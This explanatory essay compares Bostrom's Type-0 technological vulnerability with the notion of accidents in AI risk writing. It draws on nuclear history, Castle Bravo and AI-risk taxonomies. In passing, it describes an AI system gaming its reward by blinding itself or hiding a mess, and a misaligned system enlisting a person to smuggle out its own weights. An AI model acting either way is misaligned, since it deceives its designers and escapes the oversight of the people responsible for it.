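# Type-0 vulnerabilities ("surprising strangelets") and AI accident risk

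## Two ways of classifying technological catastrophe

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that carries a danger unknown to its users and whose discovery devastates civilization by default. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as part of a scheme for classifying inventions that could ruin the society that makes them. People who write about AI risk have a similar-sounding category, accidents, meaning harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Both schemes took their present shape in 2019 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is not obvious that the two categories cover the same events.

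### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Grey ones do moderate harm, or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white, and they have helped the world's population grow about a thousandfold in ten thousand years and raised incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since no society has been especially careful about what it invents, and inventions cannot be un-invented.

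He uses "technology" broadly, counting scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as balls. He also admits that the metaphor is too simple. Inventors often get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it, some balls are linked so that drawing one brings out others, and many people draw at once. The point about clues matters most for Type-0, where the clues are missing or people misread them.

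Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and some seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had such weapons. Bostrom then supposes that a bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled researchers would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have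 come too late to save many cities. The people in this scenario are no worse than the real ones, and the outcome differs only because of physics that nobody chose.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make civilization's ruin "extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

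The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which has three relevant features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited. No mechanism reliably solves worldwide coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. "Anarchic" therefore refers to individuals as well as to relations between states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, and the same gap in control would lead to far more deaths if individuals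 had the means to destroy cities.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is roughly 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and output had largely returned to its earlier level a few years later. The threshold is very high by historical standards but well below human extinction. Bostrom set it there because he thinks losses short of extinction would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving the default condition, which would take far more surveillance and something much closer to effective world governance.

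He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because devastation becomes extremely likely only if technology keeps advancing and the default condition persists. A vulnerability in this sense is an exposure that can end, for instance when a protective technology arrives.

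### Four types of vulnerability

The types differ in why an invention would lead to devastation. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. The standard example is the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes". A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. A technology that let the same five people spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release would qualify. Only a few people need to want such destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs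 to the part of the residual that no punishment could deter, or more than 8,000 people in today's population.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few strong actors, usually states, have great destructive power and incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". The United States and the Soviet Union together held some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, and many strategists credit the relative stability of the later Cold War to weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, above all submarine-launched missiles. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, or could at least have believed it would, and the other side would have known this. A government that didn't want war might then have attacked because it feared the other side would strike first.

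In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people or firms, none of them so powerful, each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and their combined actions devastate civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a counterfactual in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the same kind of emissions bring a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Harm on that scale requires very many participants, and there are that many because money and convenience appeal to nearly everyone. In a Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, only a person with very unusual values would set off a bomb in a city at great harm to himself, and the danger comes from how many people would have the means.

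Type-0 requires neither ill will nor bad incentives, only a hidden risk and people who go ahead in good faith. Bostrom nicknames it "surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe's 2021 version of the argument for a general audience, describes "easy nukes", "safe first strike" and "worse global warming" but leaves out "surprising strangelets". This may be because the essay is about policing and global governance, which do little to reveal a danger that nobody has noticed.

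### Misuse, accident and structure in AI risk

Writers on AI usually sort risks by cause. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a division into misuse and accident as the prevailing approach. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm, for example by faking video for political disruption, automating phishing, or using drones as flying bombs. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

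Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division useful but too narrow. They argued that both categories direct attention mainly to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. Remedies then tend to target the same step, as with ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk arises from the way a technology shapes the environment and incentives around it, and it can exist even when nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed.

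Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended.

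Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. Better data collection and processing might let one state find a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made any resulting war more likely, whether or not AI systems were used in the fighting. This is close to "safe first strike", with AI as the technology that makes submarines easy to track.

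They also suggest telling structural risk from the other kinds by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. A typical misuse or accident would have been much less likely if a malicious user had lost access or an engineer had been more careful, but a structural risk would have stayed about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

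Later papers used the three-part list. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) repeats it, crediting Zwetsloot and Dafoe. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as the ones that organisations need to manage.

Later writers have changed the labels more than the underlying idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

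Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, made a larger change in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They keep misuse and structural risk but replace accidents with misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. They group problems that call for similar countermeasures, and they warn that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

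### Harm that nobody wanted

The two schemes almost match. Type-1 looks like misuse on a catastrophic scale, and Type-2a and Type-2b look like structural risk. Type-0 then seems to correspond to accident, since both describe harm that nobody wanted.

The pairing is loose, however. Bostrom's types classify only technologies that would push losses past his threshold, whereas the accident category covers single events of any size, including a collision that injures one pedestrian. The two would still differ if the comparison were restricted to enormous accidents. Suppose that an AI developer knows its new system may be unsafe but launches it anyway, because a more reckless rival would otherwise launch first. If the system then does terrible damage that nobody intended, most writers on AI would call it an accident. Bostrom mentions a race of this kind and classifies it as Type-2a, because competition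 pushed the developer into a risk it could see.

Any of three criteria could decide whether a disaster is classed as an accident. The first is ignorance of the hazard, meaning that the people who went ahead did not know about the danger. The second is lack of intent, meaning that nobody meant the harm. The third is inherent destructiveness, or how much damage the technology can do in anyone's hands, regardless of what people knew or wanted. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) takes the third approach to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He sees the fundamental danger as the power that such systems would confer and the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system ever escapes control.

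The rules can give different answers for the rushed launch. It is an accident if accidents are defined by lack of intent, but not if they are defined by ignorance, since the developer knew of the risk. If the test is inherent destructiveness, the answer depends on how powerful the system was, regardless of the developer's or the rival's motives.

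## What makes a vulnerability Type-0

Bostrom uses Type-0 for a technology whose risk is hidden and for which "the default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational devastation". Each part of that definition excludes some disasters that most people would call accidents. For example, a developer who rushes out an unsafe AI system to beat a rival knows that the launch is dangerous, so the risk isn't hidden.

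### The definition clause by clause

A risk is hidden when the people using a technology have missed it or badly underestimated it, even if someone once considered it and wrongly dismissed it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet where nobody has thought of the danger of fire. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and the ground is strewn with grains of magnesium, each with a thin, inert coat of magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen anything burn and would find the idea far-fetched. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the grains alight. Magnesium burns so hot that it would break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, releasing oxygen that would feed the fire as it spread across the sands.

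In Nielsen's example, the planet's inhabitants have an easy way to destroy themselves and don't suspect it. The vulnerability is Type-0 when the planet's first chemist strikes a spark in a jar of home-made oxygen, with no idea how the sand outside will react. Once the chemistry became common knowledge, anyone could start the fire, and the vulnerability would be Type-1.

Hidden risks of this size are probably rare. Bostrom thinks the chance of accidental devastation is usually negligible, but that it could be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions without historical precedent. Nature has had billions of years to stumble on anything dangerous, which is some evidence of safety. Nielsen considers this argument for Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. He finds it reasonable in some respects to argue that if Ice-9 were easy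 to make, it would already have arisen by chance and nobody would be here to discuss it. But water molecules can be arranged in exponentially many ways, chance has tried only a tiny fraction of them, and a malicious person who understood water well could search directly for the dangerous ones. Researchers with no bad intentions seem to face a similar risk, since a new machine can also put matter into states that chance has not reached.

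The next phrase, "default outcome", refers to whatever happens when people behave normally. The Type-0 definition does not mention the semi-anarchic condition, which Bostrom's definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b each name as the default. He also describes Type-0 as "technology-fated" devastation, so a freak failure does not count. For example, a new kind of power plant that could ruin the world only if half a dozen improbable faults coincided would not be a Type-0 vulnerability, even if one day they did.

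The phrase "when it is discovered" refers to the first ordinary uses of the technology, before anyone has had a chance to learn from a smaller mishap. Taken literally, it would mean that the knowledge itself does the damage, but Bostrom writes of actors who decide to proceed with the technology, so the damage comes from use.

The definition of Type-0 doesn't specify how soon the damage must follow. In a note to his climate example, Bostrom imagines that chlorofluorocarbons, which governments phased out to protect the ozone layer, had been useful on a far larger scale and had also had dramatic but delayed effects on the climate. He offers this as a version of "worse global warming", which is Type-2b. But until somebody noticed the effect, even a well-governed world would have used the gases. If the damage were irreversible by then, the case would look like Type-0. If people noticed in time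 but kept emitting because no country wanted to stop first, it would be Type-2b.

"Inadvertent" usually means only that nobody intended the result. Bostrom uses it more narrowly, to mean also that the result came from bad luck rather than a coordination failure, in which each actor follows its own incentives, no one can bind the others, and everyone ends up worse off. His reasons for using the narrower meaning come from nuclear history.

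### The limiting case of Type-1

In a note to the definition, Bostrom suggests viewing Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. "Easy nukes", a Type-1 example, would devastate civilization only if some hundreds of people each wanted to destroy a city. A Type-0 vulnerability requires no ill-intentioned people, only "normally responsible actors" who are willing to go ahead with the technology after giving it ordinary scrutiny.

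The comparison works for the number of malicious people but not for knowledge. Members of the apocalyptic residual can exploit a Type-1 technology because they know what it does, whereas the users of a Type-0 technology would not have gone ahead if they had known what it does.

The note also introduces a standard of care. People who skipped checks that their own profession expects would hardly count as normally responsible, so a disaster they caused would be hard to classify as Type-0 even if they had no idea of the danger. Bostrom does not say how much scrutiny is ordinary, and the amount presumably varies between fields and between peace and war.

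### Igniting the atmosphere

The story behind the category begins in 1942. According to Bostrom, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures unprecedented on Earth, like those at the centre of the sun, and that these might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, immediately saw how important this was, told his superior and ordered further calculations.

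*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer travelled from Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading expert on how very hot gases cool. They concluded that it would take further experiments to confirm that the air would not undergo a runaway reaction. Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division at Los Alamos, put the probability of a chain reaction very low. But the physicists could not call ignition impossible, because nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. They tested the first bomb, Trinity, in July 1945, and the air did not ignite.

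The fullest account of the reasoning is LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Bostrom describes it as the report Oppenheimer commissioned, but Wiescher and Langanke say the three men wrote it in the year after Trinity. The scientists' confidence in 1945 must therefore have rested on earlier estimates such as Bethe's.

Burning could spread through air only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts when they fuse, which heats the gas around them. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they scatter in the hot gas. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes. As Wiescher and Langanke explain, Teller and his colleagues calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio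 of loss to gain the safety factor. The losses were always larger, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose.

Bostrom quotes the report's last lines, in which the three physicists call it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. They add that further work is "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental foundation.

That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller's group had assumed. By then, Wiescher and Langanke recount, weapons scientists also worried about underwater tests and 20-megaton hydrogen bombs, which might conceivably ignite the oceans. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 ignited neither the atmosphere nor the oceans. The measurements that firmly supported the theory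 came several years after Trinity, which would have ended life on Earth if the theory had been badly wrong.

### Castle Bravo and "Castle Bravissimo"

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated an early hydrogen bomb with lithium fuel. Its designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of lithium's two important isotopes, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction. But the other, lithium-7, contributed more of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom reports that the blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and that the fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

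Castle Bravo's true yield was nearly twice the top of the predicted range. An error range can only cover uncertainties its makers have thought of, and these designers had not thought of lithium-7 as a source of energy. The harm fell far short of civilizational devastation, so Castle Bravo was not a Type-0 event, but Bostrom uses it to show how able physicists, working on a problem they took seriously, can get a basic fact about their own device wrong.

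He writes that it was lucky the error fell in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7, human history and all life on land would have ended in 1945. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo".

Bostrom calls Castle Bravissimo an imperfect illustration of Type-0, even though it has a hidden danger, competent scientists and nobody who wanted the outcome. To show why, he supposes that careful calculations had put the probability of ignition at 1 per cent, and that it would have taken ten more years of study to prove ignition either impossible or certain. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to hold off for those ten years. (A note adds, "if 10 years, why not permanently".) But they would also have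 feared that Germany had an advanced programme and that a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world might not deter Hitler, so they could have decided that testing was the lesser risk.

In that version civilization still ends by accident, since nobody sought destruction. But the leaders went ahead only because of a rivalry that none of them could end. Bostrom therefore says that the scenario fits Type-2a ("safe first strike"), except that the harm is a risk that one side imposes on everyone. The original Castle Bravissimo is similarly ambiguous, because the wartime scientists were in a hurry and it is unclear how much this, rather than the miscalculation, would have contributed to the disaster.

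Compton's later account gives some evidence of what the people involved might have done. Nautilus relates that he told a writer about his talk with Oppenheimer and described the possible ignition of the air and sea as the ultimate catastrophe. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, in the wording given in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. This counts somewhat against the guess that rivalry would have outweighed the risk. But Compton was speaking after the event, and he never had to act on a figure of 1 per cent. The choice also would not have been his alone. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that after the war the scientists' views on the bomb carried little weight with the people who made nuclear policy.

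Germany may also have been less reckless than the Americans feared. According to a memoir by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom mentions that this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. If so, an American decision to go ahead despite the risk would have rested partly on a mistake about Germany. The case would still be Type-2a, because countries can race on the basis of a belief about a rival whether or not it is true.

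### The coordination test

The changed scenario leads Bostrom to require more than a lack of destructive intent. In a Type-0 vulnerability, the key actors would have decided to use the technology even if they had been adequately coordinated, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. They "would be wrong", and the costs would be so much larger than expected that they would devastate civilization.

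Applying the test to the 1 per cent case means asking what the leaders would have done without the war or a German programme. If they would have waited, the explosion is Type-2a. If they would have gone ahead anyway, perhaps because they wanted the energy or the knowledge and thought a 1 per cent risk acceptable, then lack of coordination played no part and the case may be Type-0. If they would have refused even with Hitler as a rival, as Compton's remark suggests he might have, there would have been no disaster to classify.

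So the type depends on what the scientists would have done without rivals. A historian could document what they knew and intended, but could only conjecture about this hypothetical choice.

Bostrom takes a cleaner example from high-energy physics. Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary atomic nuclei, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle-physics experiment starts a self-catalyzing process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter until the planet is destroyed. In other versions, an accelerator creates a stable black hole or tips the vacuum of space out of a state that only seemed stable. Physicists have assessed these possibilities and consider the chance completely negligible, but the scenario supposes that one of them happens anyway.

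The strangelet case is cleaner than the wartime one because no enemy is about to build the same machine and use it for conquest. A united world that was curious about physics would probably have run the experiment too, having seen the same reassuring analysis. But Bostrom admits in a note that coordination problems may confound this case as well, though less than the wartime one. Research funders may care more about satisfying intellectual curiosity, and less about safety and near-term benefits, than the public that pays, so accelerators may get more money than the public would choose. Nations also compete for scientific prestige, which he considers another possible coordination failure.

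The admission shows how broadly he uses the term "coordination failure". If it includes any gap between the interests of officials and taxpayers, or any national wish to be first, hardly any large technical project is free of it, and a pure case of Type-0 may be impossible to find. It seems better to treat the test as a matter of degree and ask how much the decision to proceed depended on the actors' inability to make binding agreements with one another.

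### Lost gambles and misjudged gambles

Bostrom attributes a Type-0 disaster to bad luck, and he also says that the people who went ahead were wrong. These are separate claims, because someone who takes a good bet and loses has had bad luck but has not made a mistake.

Let p be the probability of devastation that a technology's users estimate, and q the probability they would estimate if they knew all the facts. Let B be the benefit they expect, and C the harm from devastation in the same units. Coordinated users will use the technology if pC is less than B. In a lost gamble, q equals p and the bet was worth taking, but devastation happens anyway. In a misjudged gamble, q is so much larger than p that qC exceeds B, and better-informed users would have refused.

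Bostrom raises both possibilities when he writes about colliders. With enough bad luck, an event of negligible probability could occur. Or the analysis could have a hidden flaw, like the one in the Castle Bravo calculation, so that the chance was never as small as everyone thought. He considers the second far more likely in this case.

His definition fits the misjudged gamble much better. It describes actors who wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the costs, whereas someone who loses a fair bet was right to take it. The word "default" fits a lost gamble even less well. If an experiment truly has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, almost every civilization that runs it will survive, so destruction is not the default outcome of discovering it. Although "bad luck" may suggest a lost gamble, he introduces the phrase only as the opposite of coordination failure, and living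 on a planet whose air happens to burn is also bad luck.

Bostrom's clause about the default outcome rules out fair gambles, though there is some case for counting lost gambles as Type-0. The loss from any failed bet is larger than the bettor expected, and on a loose reading anyone whose bet fails was "wrong" about how it would turn out. That reading satisfies one sentence in Bostrom's explanation.

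That clause requires more than a misjudged risk. Suppose physicists estimate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, but their analysis is flawed and the real chance is one in a thousand. They have underestimated the risk by a factor of a million, and nobody would have approved the experiment knowing the real figure. Yet 999 times out of 1,000, nothing happens. If the planet is destroyed, the physicists were both wrong and unlucky, and on a strict reading the case still falls outside Type-0, because devastation is the default outcome only if q is close to one.

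The ignition case can meet that condition, because whether a given bomb sets the air alight depends on fixed facts about nuclei. Bostrom supposes that ten years of study could show the chance to be either zero or one, so the 1 per cent in his example measures the scientists' ignorance. Even if they weighed the available evidence perfectly, q was one from the beginning in a world where the air burns. "Misjudged" therefore need not mean careless, which agrees with the idea that only normally responsible people are needed. This also makes Castle Bravissimo, with its overlooked fact, a better guide to Type-0 than a roll of the dice, whatever its faults as an example of coordination.

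Because Type-0 leaves out lost gambles, a series of inventions can make devastation very likely even though none of them is a Type-0 vulnerability. Suppose that a civilization adopts 100 inventions, each worth the risk taken alone and each with an independent, correctly estimated 1 per cent chance of devastating it. The chance of devastation is about 63 per cent, and after 300 such inventions it is about 95 per cent. A united world might approve every one of them if it judged them one at a time. A sensible planner would look at the whole series, and Bostrom refers in a note to the economist Charles Jones's models of how a rational planner would balance growth against innovations that shorten lives. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about continued development making devastation very likely, as it does here, but none of the four types describes this case.

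### Does Type-0 belong in the hypothesis?

Under the hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Type-0 vulnerabilities fit that exception poorly because, by stipulation, well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead as well. A world government with perfect surveillance, acting on the same mistaken analysis, would build the same collider and destroy the planet.

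Whether this is a contradiction depends on how "unless" is read. On a weak reading, Bostrom claims only that devastation is extremely likely if the world stays as it is. A Type-0 technology makes that true, but it would make devastation just as likely in a better-governed world. On a strong reading, he also claims that leaving the default condition would prevent the devastation, which is false for Type-0. His case for more policing and global governance depends on the strong reading, but he allows for exceptions by saying that the two together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities.

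Better governance could increase the risk from Type-0 vulnerabilities. Bostrom observes in a note that world leaders with powerful surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase these vulnerabilities. In a world with many independent governments, one government may refuse to take a risk but cannot stop the others from taking it. A single government could stop everyone from taking the risk, but it could also impose its own mistake on everyone.

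There is still good reason to keep Type-0 in the typology. Black balls destroy the civilizations that invent them "invariably or by default", and Type-0 fits "invariably" at least as well as any other type because it needs neither malice nor rivalry.

The other is that a hidden danger may be discovered before it causes a catastrophe. If Bethe's estimates had shown that a bomb would certainly ignite the air, the danger would still have existed. Every government able to build a bomb would have had to refrain indefinitely, and so would every group that wanted the world to end. Bostrom argues more generally that a careful first user helps little if a rush of careless ones follows, unless the world has been stabilized by other means in the meantime. A Type-0 danger that somebody notices can turn into a Type-1 or Type-2a vulnerability, for which governance does matter.

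A Type-0 vulnerability is one way a technology can ruin its inventors, but it gives little direct support to Bostrom's conclusion. He writes that the strength of the reason for more surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. This holds for vulnerabilities that governance can remove, but dangers that a well-governed world would be just as likely to trigger add to the risk without adding much to the case for governance.

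### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković cites four published responses that examined Bostrom's policy suggestions, and finds that the debate has largely neglected which capabilities produce the vulnerabilities in the first place. He also objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. The three features of the semi-anarchic default condition matter only once a dangerous technology exists, and Ćirković asks why anyone should wait for that when innovation is itself unmanaged and could be brought under control first.

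One way to repair the misfit would be to include in the default condition the unplanned way people choose what to invent. Leaving that condition would then mean investigating technologies before developing them, which could reduce Type-0 risk. But this would change the hypothesis itself. The coordination test would also have to change, since a world that had examined its technologies so thoroughly might no longer go ahead.

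Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, much as the "tech trees" in strategy games show players which inventions lead to which others. Analysts would work out what depends on what, assess the danger of each branch, and leave the black balls in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic manages with a compact mental picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković builds on exploratory engineering, which studies devices that known physics would permit but no one can yet make. As an example of method, he cites a study of the aerospace industry that ranked technologies on several conflicting criteria and explicitly allowed for vague judgements.

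Ćirković considers the objection that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge, so the map would be blank where it is most needed. He replies that confident claims of impossibility have a poor record. Auguste Comte claimed that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that these examples do not show that the mapping problem can be solved, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on the sceptic.

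Ćirković's criticism is not quite fair to Bostrom, who grants that inventors may get clues about a ball's colour and suggests that a society try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Ćirković also allows that mapping could count as a form of the extra caution and risk assessment that Bostrom mentions. He mostly adds that these measures, which Bostrom calls weak and limited, belong near the top of the list of priorities.

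The comparison with car repair is less encouraging than it looks for Type-0 vulnerabilities, because mechanics learn which parts fail from many past breakdowns and a Type-0 technology has had none. A map could still show where a planned experiment would create unprecedented conditions, which is where Bostrom expects the hidden risks to be, so that reviewers could examine those branches more closely. It would help less with errors in what the mapmakers believe they already know. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo knew that their bomb contained lithium-7 but wrongly assumed it would not matter.

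## What "accident" means in AI risk

Bostrom classifies disasters by what people knew and whether rivalry led them to take the risk. Writers on AI usually classify harm by intent, calling it accidental if nobody meant to cause it. They don't always keep to that meaning, because in ordinary speech "accident" often also implies that nobody foresaw the harm or that nobody is to blame.

### Harm that the designer did not intend

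*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the early technical agenda for AI safety research, is the source of the usual definition. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from the poor design of real AI systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to shift the discussion from superintelligence to faults that engineers could study in existing machine-learning systems. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but treated these as separate problems.

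"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often. Sometimes the objective is right but the system learns badly, from too little data or from data that doesn't match the conditions it will work in. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. A robot trained in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

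In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Yampolskiy sorted dangerous systems partly by intent. In his table, a system can become dangerous through someone's deliberate choice, someone's mistake, its surroundings, or its own self-modification. The surroundings include freak events, such as a cosmic ray that flips the one bit of memory on which a system's friendliness depends. Harm from that would be unintended but hard to blame on poor design, so it fits the 2016 definition badly. It fits the broader definition of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, which covers unintended behaviour whatever the reason. The remedies they associate with accidents are more careful engineers, systems that people can inspect, and systems that don't fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

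Accidents are still commonly defined by lack of intent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the 2016 wording alongside that of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which describes AI safety research as a search for the causes of "unintended behavior". Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, likewise define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and so exclude accidents and incompetent use. Incompetent use is an awkward case for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, because a clumsy user can do unintended harm with a system that behaves exactly as its makers intended.

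Official bodies now tend to avoid the word "accident". The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the label "malfunctions", which is awkward for the cleaning robot because a robot that covers up a mess earns exactly the reward its designers specified, even though they didn't want that behaviour. The OECD's 2024 definitions leave out intent. They call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. A deliberate attack with an AI-guided drone and an unintended crash of a self-driving car would both count as incidents. Leaving out intent makes sense for an organisation that wants to count harms, since intent is often unclear when the reports come in, but it gives no help in deciding which incidents were accidents.

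### Unintended, unforeseen and blameless

Amodei and colleagues call accidents unintended, and also describe an accident as a case where the designer had some task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". English law already treated accidents as both unintended and unexpected in 1903, when the House of Lords took "accident" in its ordinary sense to mean a mishap "not expected or designed".

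Harm is unintended if nobody meant to cause it, unforeseen if nobody expected it, and blameless if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose a company puts a thousand delivery robots on the pavement and expects them to injure a few pedestrians a year. The injuries are unintended but foreseen. Whether the company is to blame depends on how careful it was and whether the deliveries are worth the risk.

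Whether an accident can be foreseen also depends on how specifically one describes it. Amodei and colleagues point out that designers who worry about the vase can simply penalize the robot for breaking it. But a robot might damage many other things in an office, such as walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list them all. Designers can therefore be fairly sure that a robot with a narrow objective will damage something. Anyone who has read the 2016 paper can foresee accidents of these kinds, though perhaps not the particular accident that happens.

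Under the 2016 definition, an accident can be someone's fault. One of the causes that Amodei and colleagues list is designers who "are not careful about the learning process". Some later writers have added blamelessness to the definition. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), accidents happen when systems fail in ways their designers never anticipated, even though the developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. An accident in this sense has to be unintended, unforeseen and blameless.

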